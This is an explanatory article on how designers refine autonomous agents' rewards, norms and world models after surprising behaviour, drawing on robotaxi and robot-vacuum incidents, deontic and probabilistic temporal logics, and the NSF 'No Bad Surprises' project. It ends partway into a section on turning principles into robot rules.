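# Refining an autonomous agent's norms after surprises

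## What is a surprise, and how does an agent's specification produce one?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to carry out a job people have given it. Nobody approves each step, so its designers have to settle in advance what it should do. The reward, rules and model of the world they give it for that purpose make up its *specification*. A *surprise* is behaviour that fits the specification, or follows from an error in it, but goes against what people expected. *Refinement* is a change to the specification meant to bring behaviour closer to those expectations. Logicians, roboticists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards) all work on refinement, and in each field a change that removes one surprise can cause another.

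Many of the documented cases are minor and happen at home. In January 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a 52-year-old woman who was napping on her floor in Changwon, South Korea, apparently because its sensors registered the hair as dust (The Irish Times, *South Korean woman’s hair ‘eaten’ by robot vacuum cleaner*). She could not free herself and called the fire service. Two paramedics removed the hair from the nozzle, and she escaped serious injury (TimesLIVE, *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman*, 2015).

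The start-up nuTonomy began testing self-driving cars on public roads in Singapore in the summer of 2016 and in Boston in January 2017, according to its *Quarterly AV Testing Report* (2017). In Boston the cars met flocks of seagulls, which they had not met in Singapore. A single bird looked like a small object that the software could ignore, but a dozen together looked like one large unidentified object, according to The Drive's *NuTonomy’s Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks*. The cars stopped, and their electric motors were too quiet to scare the birds away. BloombergQuint's *Self-Driving Cars Can Handle Neither Rain nor Sleet nor Snow* reports that engineers then programmed the cars to creep forward and startle the birds.

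In the summer of 2024, car horns began waking people who lived beside a San Francisco car park where the robotaxi company Waymo parked its cars at night. To prevent low-speed collisions, Waymo's software sounds a car's horn when another vehicle reverses towards it, and in the car park the driverless taxis kept setting off each other's horns. According to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*, a spokesperson said that the feature had worked well in the city, but that the company had not expected it to trigger so often in its own car parks. One neighbour, a satisfied Waymo customer, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) that there was no driver he could go down and talk to.

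None of these machines had broken down. The vacuum removed what lay on the floor, and the cars avoided obstacles and collisions.

### A robot, a box and a rug

In a toy example, a household robot has to push a box from the hall to the kitchen. The direct route crosses a pale rug and is four squares long, while the route around the rug is eight squares long. Each push moves the box one square with probability 0.8, and otherwise the box stays put. The robot receives a reward of −1 for every push and +20 when the box arrives.

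This is a complete *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of acting under uncertainty made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The states are the possible positions of the box, and the actions are pushes in the four directions. The transition probabilities are the chances that each push moves the box from one position to another, and the rewards are the numbers just given. "Markov" refers to the assumption that once the current state is known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next one.

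A *policy*, written π, is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state. Its value is the total reward that it earns on average from a starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ when the agent follows π. Since one push in five fails, moving one square takes 1.25 pushes on average. The route over the rug therefore takes an average of 5 pushes and earns 20 − 5 = 15, while the way around takes 10 and earns 20 − 10 = 10. The best policy crosses the rug, and the owner comes home to find it dirty.

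The dirty rug is a *side effect*, an unwanted effect of the agent's actions that its specification left out. The owner might respond with a *norm*, a statement of what an agent must, may or must not do, such as "the robot must not push boxes across the rug". Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, gives such statements an exact form. Engineers can build a norm into the specification as a rule that excludes some policies, or as a penalty subtracted from the *task reward*, the reward for the assigned job. Here the penalty has to exceed 5 per crossing. With a smaller penalty, the short route across the rug still earns the most reward, so the robot keeps taking it.

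### Where the specification falls short

The problem with the rug arose because the owner cares about it but the reward has no term for it, so the policy that scores best ignores it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a self-driving car passes its tests for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules, then drives through puddles at full speed and splashes people nearby. If the objective is to minimize travel time, driving through puddles at full speed is optimal.

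Sometimes an agent with a sensible reward surprises people by breaking a norm that nobody wrote down. In May 2026 residents of a dead-end street in Atlanta complained that empty Waymo taxis kept circling their cul-de-sac. One neighbour counted about fifty between six and seven in the morning, according to WSB-TV's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, circle cul-de-sac for hours with no passengers*. Nobody cited a traffic law against it, but the residents thought that a car with no passenger to collect has no reason to be on a small residential street. Waymo said it had already dealt with the routing, but did not answer a question from Straight Arrow's *Empty Waymo self-driving cars are going in circles in these Atlanta cul-de-sacs* about why the cars had gathered there, so a mapping fault is also possible. Kasenberg, of Tufts University, points out that people may have too many norms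 for designers to program in advance, and that norms vary between cultures, change over time and can conflict with one another.

A surprise can also come from a world model that lacks a relevant feature. This source is harder to repair because no reward defined over the model's states can distinguish two situations that the model represents as the same state, even if they differ for people. A policy assigns an action to each state, so it must treat those situations alike. Suppose the owner of the box robot penalizes entering the squares where the rug lies, and later moves the rug. The state records where the box is but nothing about the rug, so the robot will still avoid the old squares and may well cross the rug in its new place.

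The accident in Changwon looks like a gap of this sort. The machine could detect dust and obstacles, but presumably had no category for hair attached to a sleeping person. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar describe the accident as a problem with the Roomba that appeared only when the product reached Asia, where more people sleep on the floor. It is doubtful that the machine was a Roomba, because the Roomba's maker, iRobot, denied that it was one of its models, as Crowe (2015) noted in an update to *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*. Living habits still plausibly matter, but the accident cannot show what happened to one product when it moved between markets.

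A crash on 8 May 2026 is a more serious example. Police officers were directing traffic by hand, and a Waymo taxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the taxi rolled forward into another vehicle, according to the recall filing that AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises. One reading is that the software acted on what its sensors could detect at that moment and kept no lasting record of the order to stop. In MDP terms, the state would then have violated the Markov assumption, because it left out a past event that mattered for the next step.

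One incident often has several possible explanations, and each calls for a different repair. The honking in San Francisco could have come from a missing penalty for noise, a missing norm about quiet at night, or a model with no feature that distinguished a car park full of robotaxis from a street full of distracted drivers. A penalty for noise would make the cars quieter everywhere, including where a horn prevents a crash, while a feature for the company's own car parks would not change how they behave on streets.

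A surprise therefore depends on somebody's expectations as well as on the code. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue in *Goal Alignment* that most research on misspecified objectives has focused on how hard complex objectives are to write, and has overlooked a more basic cause, the gap between the behaviour people expect and the behaviour the agent produces. The owner of the box robot may have expected it to lift the box, and a reward for delivery would have been a good instruction for a robot that lifts. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) also focuses on mismatched expectations, and criticises earlier methods for leaving the definition of a wrong reward implicit. On this view, an explanation can sometimes remove a surprise without any change to the machine.

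### Why a side effect need not mean a wrong goal

Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that a bad outcome doesn't always mean the agent had the wrong goal. An agent whose objective conflicts with human values is more likely to cause side effects, they write, but an agent with a legitimate objective can also cause them if its knowledge is incomplete or if it works in an environment different from those where its designers trained and tested it (a difference called distributional shift).

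The gulls are their example. The objective was right, because passengers want a car that does not run into things, but the software did not account for birds flying off when a car edges towards them. Engineers added this to the transition model of the MDP and did not need to change the reward. No policy can avoid some other side effects. If every road to the destination has puddles, the car will either splash somebody or stay at home. Users who learn this may accept the car as it is, and Saisubramanian and colleagues do not attribute this case to misaligned values either.

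Whether the dirty rug reveals a wrong goal depends on what "goal" means. If it means everything the owner cares about, the goal was wrong, because the reward left out the rug. If it means only the assigned job, the goal was fine and the specification was incomplete. The narrower meaning is more practical because it lets engineers keep the part of the specification that already works and add to it, for instance by supplementing the task reward with a *penalty function*, a learned function that penalizes actions with side effects. Rewriting the whole reward would put the deliveries at risk.

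### Which side effects can engineers repair in service?

Saisubramanian and colleagues sort side effects by seven properties. Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Property | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Splashed pedestrians fall in the middle; failure to detect a construction worker's hand gestures is safety-critical |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Paint covers a mark on a wall; a broken vase stays broken |
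| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Puddles lie on every road to the destination |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A box-pushing robot dirties rugs often if rugs cover most of the home |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot sometimes slips while pushing a box, and only a fifth of the slips scratch the wall |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | The robot's sensors detect the scratch, but nothing in its software marks scratches as unwanted |
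| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | A car that gulls have stopped cannot finish its trip; a dirty rug does not stop the box |

Whether an agent can keep working during the repair depends mostly on how severe the side effect is. For safety-critical effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues expect engineers to redesign the model and test it extensively before redeploying it. Mild effects need little action. The researchers conjecture, without giving a count, that many side effects lie in between, serious enough to need attention but not to justify suspending the service, and that the agent can adapt to these while it keeps working.

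Waymo's recalls of November 2026 show that an operator can respond to a serious fault without suspending its whole service. Its cars had missed hand signals, which is close to the article's own example of a safety-critical failure, and the company corrected the fault through software updates between mid-September and early November while the fleet kept running. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that when cars entered closed motorway lanes, a separate fault, the company stopped all motorway trips but let the cars continue on local roads. Full suspension can also do harm if the machines are otherwise safer than the alternative. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety figure that Waymo's cars had roughly 65 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, though some critics want more testing before anyone certifies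 such gains.

Observability determines how the agent can learn about the problem. When a person supplies feedback, the agent may only need to detect the conditions that trigger the side effect. Without that feedback, it has to recognise that the effect is unwanted, which takes much broader knowledge of the world. Avoidability determines how complete the repair can be. If the effect is unavoidable, someone has to say how much task performance the agent may give up to reduce it, an allowance called *slack*. The owner of the box robot would have to allow a slack of 5 to keep the rug clean.

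The other properties affect how much evidence a repair can draw on. Trial and error is a poor way to learn about irreversible effects. An effect that blocks the task is easy to notice because the task fails, but one that doesn't can go unnoticed for months. Rare or random effects produce few examples, and little research addresses them. Of the ten methods that Saisubramanian and colleagues compare, eight address deterministic side effects, and the other two do not distinguish between deterministic and random ones.

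### The "No Bad Surprises" project

The project "No Bad Surprises: Aligning Agent Behavior with Human Norms via Specification Refinements" studies this whole problem. Its principal investigators are Sandhya Saisubramanian and Houssam Abbas at Oregon State University, Joydeep Biswas at the University of Texas at Austin and Shlomo Zilberstein at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It belongs to the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) set up with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered 10 million dollars a year for two years, in grants of up to 1.5 million. Its list of undesirable behaviours includes crashes, prediction errors and silent failures such as "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is nearly a definition of a surprise. According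 to Alur (2025), the need for safe operation in control and robotics prompted the programme.

Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues, in *No Bad Surprises*, aim for a formal design pipeline that reduces surprises of this kind. Their technical objectives are these:

- to train reinforcement-learning agents under norms written in deontic logic;
- to generate norms that would surprise the engineer, and so bring "unknown unknowns" to light before the agent does;
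- to let the agent reason about what it should know, given what it should do, and explain its actions in logical terms;
- to build *runtime monitors*, programs that watch a running agent and report when it breaks a stated property or is about to, together with a "meta-reasoner" that weighs several objectives to restore safety.

The group also planned to work with Agility Robotics and Toyota and to teach undergraduates. Its early work covers training agents under explicit norms, methods for learning preferences from people's feedback, and a navigation system for city streets that its developers tried on a two-kilometre route.

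In Oregon State University's *‘Moral’ machines*, Abbas gives the example of a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. It has to fly fast because patients are waiting, but also keep risk low for people on the ground. Abbas's part of the project is to translate such demands into formulas and compute a controller that is mathematically guaranteed to meet them. He leaves it to others to decide what is ethical. The guarantee therefore covers only the norms that somebody stated, but according to the project, bad surprises often come from implicit ones. Without the search for missing norms, a controller could be proven to meet every stated norm and still behave in ways that people later object to.

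### The cycle of refinement

Refinement has five steps: finding the gap, asking people, revising the norm, changing the behaviour, and checking the result. Designers can find a gap before deployment by searching for norms they forgot, or afterwards through a monitor or a complaint. The owner's complaint about the rug does not yet show what to change, so somebody has to ask her whether she objects to dirt or to any box on the rug. Her answer determines whether a clean box is allowed there.

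Suppose her revised norm is that no box may cross the rug unless the other way is blocked. Engineers (or the agent itself) then compute a new policy that obeys it, and the robot takes the long way round. It now makes ten pushes on average instead of five, all on bare floor and some outside the room where a baby sleeps. Only the last step, the check, would reveal this, and only if the checker considers more than the rug. The steps are the same for agents built on language models, although the norms are often written in ordinary prose.

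Real repairs go wrong in similar ways. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that Waymo's engineers updated their software at least twice after the honking began on 28 July 2024, but the honking came back. A neighbour who filmed the car park noticed that the honking got worse when the cars bunched up or queued back into the street. In Atlanta, a resident tried their own repair by putting a children-at-play sign in the road. Taxis stopped entering the cul-de-sac, but at one point eight were stuck at its entrance, trying to turn round.

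## How can a norm be written so that an agent can be checked against it?

The owner of the box robot knows what she means by "no boxes on the rug", but a program that checks the robot needs more detail. If a push can send a box the wrong way, someone has to decide how certain the robot must be of keeping boxes off the rug, and what it should do if one ends up there anyway. Logicians have worked on such questions since the 1950s, and a group at Oregon State University has adapted their answers to agents that maximize a reward.

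### Why keep the norm out of the reward?

A penalty was enough for the box robot because any value above 5 per crossing made it go around the rug, but that example had only one norm and one number to find. Makarova and Abbas (2025) describe a harder case in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A home-care robot reminds an elderly person to take her medication, helps her in and out of the shower and makes breakfast, and it earns more reward the sooner it finishes. People expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days. She may also linger over her coffee. To use penalties here, a designer would have to weigh each of these expectations against the time saved and against the other expectations.

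The reward would also have to take account of the past, because "breakfast after the shower" depends on what happened earlier. In an MDP, the reward depends on the current state. Engineers can add the past to the state, but every yes-or-no fact the robot has to remember can double the number of states. Makarova and Abbas add that no single numerical reward is enough for some common goals. They disagree on this with Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, who proposed in 2016 to treat ethical dilemmas with ordinary reinforcement learning.

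Makarova and Abbas therefore leave the job in the task reward and write the norm separately, as a logical formula φ. The agent's problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi}(s_0)\quad\text{over all policies } \pi \text{ that satisfy } \phi.$$

Because φ is a separate formula, engineers can change it without touching the task reward and work out what the change implies before the agent acts. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, contrasts this with norms that a system learns from training data, where there is no clear way to predict how new data will affect the norms it already follows. Norms added as terms in a reward have much the same weakness. However, a separate formula is more rigid. A large gain can outweigh a small breach if the norm is a penalty, but not if it is a constraint, and if no policy satisfies φ, the problem has no solution.

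### What happens and what ought to happen

Engineers often write requirements in a temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The best known is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a single sequence of events. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, list four statements about a car that an adequate logic has to keep apart:

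- The car will eventually change lanes (perhaps because it skids).
- The car sees to it that it changes lanes.
- The car can change lanes.
- The car ought to change lanes.

LTL can express the first but cannot distinguish it from the other three. Its operator for "always" or "necessarily" cannot stand for "ought", because whatever is necessarily true is true, so every obligation would be met. But a car whose brakes have failed ought to stop at the stop sign and doesn't. This reading also gives no way to work out what the car should do next, because "p is necessary, and p is false" is a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

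Temporal logic is still useful for norms despite this argument. An engineer can write "the car always stops at stop signs", test a car against the formula and treat a failure as a violation. The "ought" then comes from how the engineer uses the formula. That is adequate until a program has to reason about the norms themselves, for example to work out what follows when one is broken. Neufeld reaches a similar position in a dissertation at TU Wien, arguing that reinforcement learning under LTL constraints falls short for normative reasoning, but also giving a method for turning certain systems of norms into LTL specifications.

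### Adding probabilities

LTL has no probabilities either, and an agent that sometimes makes mistakes can seldom guarantee an outcome. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) puts a bound on the probability of an event instead. The formula $P_{\ge 0.9}[\mathrm{F}\,goal]$ means that the agent eventually reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9. F stands for "eventually" (or "in the future"), G for "always" and U for "until". A number attached to F sets a time limit.

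Once the box robot has a fixed policy, it has no choices left, and the MDP becomes a *Markov chain*, a model in which chance alone determines the next state. Every PCTL formula is then either true or false of the starting state.

| Formula | Meaning | Over the rug | Around the rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P_{\ge 0.9}[\mathrm{F}^{\le 6}\,kitchen]$ | The box arrives within 6 pushes with probability at least 0.9 | True (0.901) | False (0) |
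| $P_{\ge 0.9}[\mathrm{F}^{\le 12}\,kitchen]$ | The same, within 12 pushes | True (above 0.999) | True (0.927) |
| $P_{\ge 1}[\neg rug\ \mathrm{U}\ kitchen]$ | The box is certain to stay off the rug until it reaches the kitchen | False (0) | True (1) |

Anyone who writes such a formula has to choose the threshold. Makarova and Abbas concede that a figure like 0.5 can look arbitrary, but say engineers often derive it from the failure rates of components and a broader argument about what is acceptable. That works for a motor, but the source of the figure is less clear for a norm about good manners.

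PCTL still only describes behaviour. The route over the rug does not satisfy the last formula in the table, but nothing in the logic marks it as wrong. Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha (2024) draw the same conclusion in *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents* and build a deontic logic on top of PCTL.

### From values to obligations

That logic is *Expected Act Utilitarianism* (EAU), which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas designed for MDPs in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022). EAU represents time as a tree. Each branching point is a *moment*, and each complete path through the tree is a *history*, one way everything could turn out. An action is the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it.

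An agent α *sees to it that* A if A holds in every history that its action leaves open, so chance can't prevent A. The notation is [α cstit: A], where "stit" abbreviates "sees to it that" and the c stands for Chellas, after the logician Brian Chellas. An agent that tosses a coin sees to it that the coin lands, but not that it lands heads.

Each history has a value, for instance the sum of its rewards. When no later choice affects the outcome, the value Q(K) of an action K is the average over its histories, weighted by their probabilities:

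$$Q(K)=\sum_{h\in K}\Pr(h)\cdot \mathrm{Value}(h).$$

If the agent still has choices to make, the calculation assumes that it will make the best ones:

$$Q(K)=\sum_{m'}\Pr(m'\mid m)\cdot\max_{K'}Q(K').$$

Here m is the present moment, m′ ranges over the moments that can follow K, and K′ ranges over the actions available there. The *optimal* actions are those with the highest Q. An agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A:

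$$\otimes[\alpha\ cstit: A]\quad\text{if and only if}\quad K\subseteq |A| \text{ for every optimal } K,$$

where |A| is the set of histories in which A holds. If two actions tie for best, only what both of them guarantee is obligatory.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the definitions with a tree of five histories. The agent chooses between K1 and K2 at the first moment. K1 leads to a second moment, where the agent chooses between K3 and K4. If the agent chooses K2, chance decides the rest. H and T can stand for heads and tails of a coin.

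| History | Choices | Probability after the last choice | What holds | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | K1, then K3 | 1.0 | A | 7 |
| h2 | K1, then K4 | 0.7 | B and H | 8 |
| h3 | K1, then K4 | 0.3 | B and T | 4 |
| h4 | K2 | 0.5 | B and H | 10 |
| h5 | K2 | 0.5 | B and T | 5 |

At the later choice, Q(K3) is 7.0 and Q(K4) is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, so the agent would choose K3, and Q(K1) is therefore 7.0. Q(K2) is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, which makes K2 the only optimal action. B holds in both of K2's histories, so the agent ought to see to it that B. It has no obligation to bring about H, which fails in h5, but it ought to ensure that H has a probability of at least 0.5.

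EAU compares actions by their expected values. It adapts Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU), a logic by the philosopher John Horty in which one action beats another only if all its possible outcomes are at least as good as all the outcomes of the other. K2 can end at 5 and K1 at 8, so in DAU neither beats the other, both are optimal, and the obligation to ensure B disappears. Using expected values settles more cases, but an action with a small chance of disaster can still have the highest expected value. To guard against this, designers need a separate norm that limits the probability of the disaster.

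### One moment or a whole policy

Suppose a designer raises the value of h1 from 7 to 10. Q(K3) and Q(K1) both rise to 10, which exceeds 7.5, so K1 becomes the only optimal action at the first moment. K1 leaves three histories open. A holds in h1 and B holds in the other two, so K1 guarantees neither. At this moment the agent is obligated to ensure that one of them holds, but not to ensure A or B in particular.

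The result changes if the definition covers the whole policy. The optimal policy takes K1 and then K3, which leaves only h1, so the agent ought to see to it that A. This is a *strategic* obligation, while one based on the first action alone is *momentary*. The momentary version makes no assumption about what the agent will do later, so it suits an agent that somebody may interrupt or retrain halfway. The strategic version seems more natural for software that will carry out its policy to the end. Makarova and Abbas use strategic obligations, as do the 2024 experiments.

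The small refinement to h1 also had a side effect. A designer who changed h1 to make A more attractive would also have removed the obligation to ensure B, and might never have noticed without recalculating the obligations.

### The check, step by step

A *model checker* is a program that determines whether a formula holds in a model. The following procedure determines whether an agent has a strategic obligation to ensure φ, where φ is a PCTL formula.

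1. Solve the MDP for its optimal policy. Value iteration does this by recomputing the value of each state from the values of its successors until the numbers settle.
2. Remove every action that the optimal policy does not take, which leaves a Markov chain.
3. Test φ on this chain with a PCTL model checker.
4. If φ holds, the agent has the obligation. If several policies tie for best, φ has to hold under each of them.

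For a momentary obligation, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's algorithm removes alternatives only in the state being checked and leaves later choices open. It then passes the resulting model to PRISM, an existing model checker.

The third step is to solve a set of linear equations. The checker first marks the states from which the event is certain (probability 1) and those from which it is impossible (probability 0). The probability at every other state is the weighted average of the probabilities at its successors. For example, when the box is one square from the kitchen, its chance x of ever arriving satisfies x = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × x, which gives x = 1, so the box eventually arrives even though pushes can fail.

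Abbas and colleagues tried the check on cartpole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Their MDP had 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, and they wrote 20 formulas to test as strategic obligations. They published times for seven of the formulas, and each of those checks took between 20.7 and 25.0 seconds on a 2.7 GHz laptop processor, which is fast enough for a designer to try many candidate norms in a day. But cartpole involves no social norms, and the formulas only bounded probabilities over labelled regions of the model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle a model of this size, but it provides little evidence about whether people can express their norms in it.

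An agent can also have an obligation and not meet it. The first two steps construct ideal behaviour under the given reward, and a trained agent may fall short of that. To check the agent itself, engineers have to replace the optimal policy with the agent's actual one and run only the third step. In either case the result applies to the MDP, so if the model lacks a feature, such as the rug that the owner moved, a formula can hold in the model but fail in the house.

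The check can expose a conflict between an agent's job and a norm, as it does for the drone in Oregon State's hospital example. The drone's reward is 10 points for reaching the hospital and −1 for every other square, so the optimal policy takes the shortest route. Abbas and colleagues want it to stay out of a children's playground with probability at least 0.75. The optimal policy does not meet this norm, and a route that does is almost twice as long even in the best case.

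### After a norm has been broken

People often have expectations about what should happen after a failure. In an example by Abbas and colleagues, an agent ought to keep the medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet is not full, the agent ought to place an order next. Logicians call the second duty a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which applies when another obligation has been broken. An agent that knows only the first duty may behave well until its first mistake and then surprise people by doing something nobody wanted.

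In the standard test case, a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) explain in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* why the oldest system, Standard Deontic Logic, fails on this case. In that logic, if one thing implies another and the first is obligatory, so is the second. A white fence is a fence, so an obligation to have a white fence implies an obligation to have a fence, which contradicts the first rule. Two contradictory obligations then make everything obligatory.

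An inland cottage owner with a white fence still breaks the rule against fences, although a white fence is better than one of another color. Treating the white fence as an exception would hide that violation. Hatschka and colleagues include a true exception in their version, under which a cottage by the sea may have a fence, so an owner there breaks no rule.

A ranking of outcomes avoids the contradiction. In Shea-Blymyer's DAU treatment, having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7. The best action overall is to build no fence. Among the histories that contain a fence, the best has a white one, so given a fence, it ought to be white. Both obligations follow from the same ranking, so nobody has to write the second one separately.

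The original version of EAU has no operator for conditions of this kind. For a test with the drone, Abbas and colleagues worked around the gap. The drone's first duty was to reach a checkpoint with probability at least 0.7. If it went north instead, it then ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6. They forced the model north and confirmed that the second obligation held from there. This approach suits violations that already lie in the past. It would not by itself handle the fence, because there a single act both breaks the first rule and settles the colour. (Norms that also end at a deadline need further machinery, which belongs with the revision of norms.)

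Obligations that an agent cannot meet are harder to check. In EAU, "ought" implies "can", which seems fair to the agent but has odd results. If every road has puddles, the self-driving car has no obligation to avoid splashing people. Read literally, the definition even implies that the car ought to splash somebody, since every optimal action ends that way. Shea-Blymyer objects that people can reason about norms that nobody can meet, and would still paint their fences white even if every cottage had to have a fence. The logic also rules out real dilemmas, because an agent can never be obliged both to ensure A and to prevent it. If people state two conflicting norms, the check will fail for at least one, but it won't show which should take priority.

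Norms have to account for situations in which an agent cannot obey them. In their 2020 analysis, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated parts of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division, into DAU. The rule "Do not hit someone from behind" becomes impossible to obey once a collision is unavoidable, so they reworded it as a duty not to cause such a collision deliberately, where "deliberately" means that the car could have done otherwise.

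"Right-of-way is given, not taken" was harder to translate. In the obvious translation, each car ought to ensure that it either stays where it is or has been given the right of way by all the others. But if a car slides forward on a wet road, it can no longer stay where it is, so it is now obligated to make all the other drivers give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas fixed this by splitting the rule in two. The cars as a group ought to grant somebody the right of way, and no single car may proceed without it.

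### Where does the duty come from?

EAU derives obligations from the agent's own reward, so a bad reward produces bad obligations. Under the box robot's original reward, its best policy crosses the rug, so by EAU's definition the robot *ought* to take the box that way. With a penalty of 5 for crossing, the two routes tie and there is no obligation either way. Above 5, the robot ought to keep off the rug, even though the owner's expectation has not changed.

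Good rewards can also produce strange obligations, because anything that happens to be true of every optimal action is obligatory. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out in the 2020 analysis that if all the best histories share some pattern of motor energy use, the car ought to use energy that way, even though nobody considered energy when assigning the values.

The objection is decisive if "ought" means what is morally right, but the designers of EAU do not claim that it does. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that "utilitarian" in the name refers only to the use of utilities and commits nobody to an ethical theory. In their account, an obligation is a state of affairs that the agent is seeking, perhaps without its designers' knowledge. They imagine a nurse robot that has the expected obligation to help its patient, and also one to speed away to the next patient with probability at least 0.4. A designer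 would want to know about the second obligation, even though nobody would defend it as a duty.

On this reading, the logic is a tool for diagnosis, and the robot's obligation to cross the rug accurately reflects a faulty specification. This reading also fits the "No Bad Surprises" project, in which Saisubramanian and colleagues trace surprises to a mismatch between the norms an agent has and the norms its designers expect it to have. EAU supplies the norms the agent has, but people have to supply the expected ones.

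The difficulty returns when designers use the same formulas to impose norms, because the norm then comes from outside the task reward. Makarova and Abbas try to keep the link between duty and utility by assuming a second reward, $R_d$ (the d is for "deontic"), under which an agent acts optimally exactly when it meets the norm. The agent would first find all policies that maximize $R_d$, then choose the one among them that earns the most task reward. Nobody writes $R_d$ down, and it may be impossible to write. Earlier work has shown that, for some LTL requirements, no step-by-step reward can ensure that the best policy satisfies the requirement. Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same holds for PCTL, though this is not known.

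If Makarova and Abbas are right, the value would have to belong to whole histories, and deciding which histories deserve a high value would, they write, require a logical statement of what makes a history good. The utility was supposed to identify the best histories, in which the norm holds, but assigning it depends on a prior statement of which histories are best. They call this a circularity and accept that it seems to make a deontic utility unnecessary, contrary to the basic premise of "sees to it that" logics that obligations come from utilities.

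They leave the problem open. They see no philosophical difficulty in assigning values to whole histories, although an agent might need unlimited memory to track them. In a footnote, they mention that van Berkel and Lyon have built a logic of this family without utilities. Their own algorithm never uses $R_d$, because its proof needs only the PCTL part of the norm.

That makes the circularity harmless for engineering, but when people supply the norm, deriving it from a utility adds little. The agent is checked against the PCTL formula, and the utility behind it is a formality. Deriving duties from utilities is much more useful when designers already have a reward and want to know which duties follow from it.

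Some related logics change what obligations are based on. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) also derives them by maximizing an expected value, but uses a "deontic value" that measures how desirable outcomes are. The obligations would then depend on how carefully the deontic value is specified, not on the task reward. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) bases obligations on what the agent believes. This matters for cases like the Waymo taxi that rolled forward when traffic hid the police officer. If its software took the junction to be clear, the taxi may have done what it ought to have done given that belief.

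Designers can also write norms directly, without deriving them from a reward. Hatschka and colleagues do this with answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which each norm has a priority and the program looks for the solution with the least serious violations. If several minor norms together should outweigh a major one, someone still has to assign numerical weights. Scheutz and Little instead have the agent learn from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in which states. Designers then don't have to write the norms themselves, but the learned norms depend on which situations the experts demonstrated.

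## How can designers find missing norms before deployment?

A model checker can test the box robot against the norm "no boxes on the rug" only after someone has thought of that norm. The owner herself may not have known she had it until the rug first got dirty. Designers can look for such norms earlier by questioning people systematically, working out which duties a design already implies, comparing the agent's likely behaviour with what people expect, or trying the agent out in simulation.

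### From a principle to a rule

People usually state their values in general terms, but a robot needs specific instructions. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for turning such values into instructions. It focuses on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms, and its example is a robot that helps people dress at home.

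A group of users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers first lists the principles that matter for the job, such as autonomy and privacy. For each principle, the group chooses a concrete stand-in, such as the user's instructions for autonomy, and matches it to something the robot can do. Since this robot understands speech and can operate the curtains, the group writes a preliminary rule that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to.

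The group then asks how the rule could violate another principle. Neighbours might see a half-dressed user through the window, so the group adds an exception that if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. The group examines the new rule in the same way. Refusing the instruction may make the user very upset, so the group adds a further exception that the robot opens the curtains if an undressed user is highly distressed.

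Each exception added to prevent a surprise allows a new one. Under the last exception, the robot will expose an undressed person to the street when that person may be least able to think about it. Townsend and colleagues treat this loss of privacy as a trade-off for the group to negotiate. The robot also has to recognise distress. Using software that recognises emotions may create a legal duty to tell the user, so they add that to their list of rules.

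Townsend and colleagues do not expect the group to find every exception. The group stops when more work would no longer increase its confidence in the rule, but it can be confident because no member has met a case that needs an exception. The researchers offer the procedure as a proof of concept and do not compare its rules with those that engineers would have written alone.

### One rule, from principle to test

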